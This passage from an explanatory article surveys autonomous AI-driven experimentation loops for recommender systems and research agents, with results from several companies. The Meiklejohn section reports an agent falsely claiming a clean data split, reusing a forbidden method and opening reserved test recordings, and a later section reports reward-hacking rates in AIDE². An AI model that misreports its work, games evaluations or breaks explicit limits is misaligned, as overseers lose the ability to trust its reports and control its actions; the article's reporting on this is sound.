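In one pair of experiments, the agent used a live result to revise its proposal. It first proposed ranking videos higher if people tended to share, save or replay them, which raised watch time by only 0.021%. The agent reasoned that this also promoted low-quality viral videos, so the second version counted the signal only above a threshold, adjusted its weight according to how active each user was, and started from a score based on viewing time. This version raised watch time by 0.071%. It made all three changes at once, so the result doesn't confirm the agent's diagnosis.

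### A record of 1,586 evaluations

NetEase, a Chinese games company, used a similar loop for several months on DASHEN, its app for players. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) reconstructed 1,586 completed evaluations from the logs in *AutoLR*. In each round, several model-driven agents proposed and criticised ideas, fixed rules determined which idea to test next, and an agent wrote the code. After a switch to cheaper DeepSeek models, the language model cost only 3 to 4 yuan per round, excluding the computing cost of training the recommender.

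Nine changes passed the company's launch review after live tests. Their separate gains in viewing time add up to 10.83%, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this sum is not an estimate of the combined effect. They also decline to attribute the gains to any part of the system. The logs don't link each launched change to the offline evaluation behind it, and nobody tested the loop with parts removed on an equal budget. They report the live results without confidence intervals or the number of candidates that failed.

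About 70 of the 1,586 evaluations led the loop to adopt a new baseline, each based on a single run. The reference threshold for a worthwhile gain was 0.001, while the middle half of all measured changes spanned 0.0012 to 0.0013. That spread mixes real differences with noise, and the team had switched off the feature that would have measured the noise. Some of the accepted changes may therefore have been lucky, and every later experiment built on them. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet". They recommend repeating a promising run before making it the new baseline, but haven't tested how much this would help.

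### Fewer operational failures

In *Auto-RecSys*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) at Meta measured progress by how often an agent had to recover from operational failures, such as a rejected training job or the wrong software version. The agent keeps a playbook for each recommendation model, with procedures that work, past errors and their fixes, and reads it at the start of every session.

Over 31 rounds on one model, fixes fell from 4.0 per round at first to 1.3 in rounds 5 to 20. At round 21, the team switched to a new baseline that needed different hardware and software, and each of the next five rounds needed fixes. The last six rounds averaged 0.5 fixes, and five of them needed none. Types of error tended to disappear once the playbook contained a remedy, which suggests that the playbook helped. But the team didn't test an agent without a playbook for comparison, and human engineers may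 also have become better at setting up the experiments. The count also excludes bugs in the code for new ideas and doesn't measure whether the ideas improved.

After the switch, six ideas in a row that had helped the old baseline failed on the new one. The agent concluded that the new baseline already captured the information those ideas had provided, and moved on to ideas designed for it.

New entries go into the playbook without a separate test. Li and colleagues consider this fairly safe because the playbook's list of dead ends records real failures. But a real failure can lead to a wrong lesson, as in the invented classifier example. This is probably less common with operational errors, because an error message often identifies the cause and a successful retry confirms the fix.

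### Where people still decide

The systems differ in how far they can go before a person has to approve something.

| System | What the loop does by itself | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Chandran and colleagues) | Writes or configures experiments, runs them, keeps or rejects changes | Scores, limits and instructions; changes of direction for the sorting system |
| YouTube (Wang and colleagues) | Proposes and trains models, chooses and runs live tests | The initial research idea and the final review of results |
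| Kuaishou (*AgentX*) | Proposes ideas, writes code, runs and analyses live tests | Which ideas go ahead and which results launch |
| NetEase (Zhang and colleagues) | Everything up to a candidate ready for live testing | Objectives, protected metrics, entry to live tests and full launch |
| Meta (Li and colleagues) | Writes code, trains models, recovers from failures, analyses results | In the supervised mode, ideas, code, training jobs and results; in the autonomous mode, mainly which ideas to pursue |

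Meta's team reports that supervised use cuts the hands-on time per idea from hours or days to minutes, but doesn't give detailed timings. It recommends the autonomous mode only for low-risk ideas on a model with a mature playbook, because an unsupervised agent may spend days of training on a poor idea.

### A project that had to be thrown away

In *Science at LLM Speed*, the software researcher Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) describes what went wrong after giving an agent more freedom. The aim was a program that could identify songs during live shows by the band Goose. The agent chose its own experiments, wrote the code and interpreted the results without approval at each step. After some early success, it moved on to the harder question of how to detect when the band was improvising.

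Meiklejohn had told the agent to keep training and test data apart, but it was comparing pairs of recordings and split the pairs at random, so the same performance could appear in both sets. The agent still reported a clean split. The improvisation detector also relied on a crude rule that treated the first and last 90 seconds of each track as composed and everything between them as improvised. Meiklejohn then had the detector tested on 44 performances not used to set its thresholds, 38 of them long enough to use. It repeatedly mistook changes within the composed music for improvisation, and by then a public web page already described the detector.

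Meiklejohn started again with a written method that ruled out the 90-second division and reserved five songs for a final test. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the agent's first program used that division again, and later analyses inherited it. The agent also opened 22 of the 25 reserved recordings while it was still choosing its method. After Meiklejohn deleted both projects, 1,120 files of old measurements remained in shared storage. A later project loaded 131 of them, with little effect on its results.

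This is one person's account of one project, so it can't show how common such failures are. But the error spread as one would expect from the controlled experiments, from a hidden assumption into charts, draft articles and listening tests sent to friends. As at Amazon, the agent repeated a rejected choice despite a written prohibition. Meiklejohn proposes controls that the program itself enforces, such as making the reserved files inaccessible and stopping any run whose code contradicts its stated method.

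The original goal proved easier to achieve. At a show in August 2026, the song guesser proposed the right title at least once for 10 of 12 performances. It also wrongly changed songs three times, and Meiklejohn says the record is too incomplete to calculate an accuracy score for the whole show.

### Infrastructure and the search code itself

AlphaEvolve has also improved Google's own computing infrastructure. Google reported in 2025 that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and that a faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures compare the new code with the code it replaced, so they measure the improvement but not how much the evolutionary search contributed to it.

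A loop can also work on its own search code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) presents AIDE², which has two loops. The inner loop is a research agent that improves programs for a range of AI research tasks. The outer loop is an agent that rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a new version only if it does better on data the research agent never sees. The outer loop accepted seven successive improvements in one unattended eight-day run. On benchmarks kept out of the search, the resulting agents matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years.

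On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The outer loop had no instruction to reduce it. The hidden data may explain the drop, since a trick that raises only the visible score wouldn't help a new version get accepted. But this was one run, so it's unclear how reliably the method would reduce reward hacking.

### How common these loops are

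Nie and colleagues, who studied batch sizes and record lengths, cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated optimisation.

The industrial reports from 2026 suggest that use has since grown, at least among companies that run large recommendation systems. At NetEase, the loop has become the main way to make routine model improvements in the two feeds studied, and the company has extended it to search, user growth and commercial products. YouTube has used its system on more than one part of the site. These companies already had automatic training, reliable metrics and a steady supply of users for live tests, which most builders of agents lack, so their experience is a poor guide to how much the 9% figure has changed.
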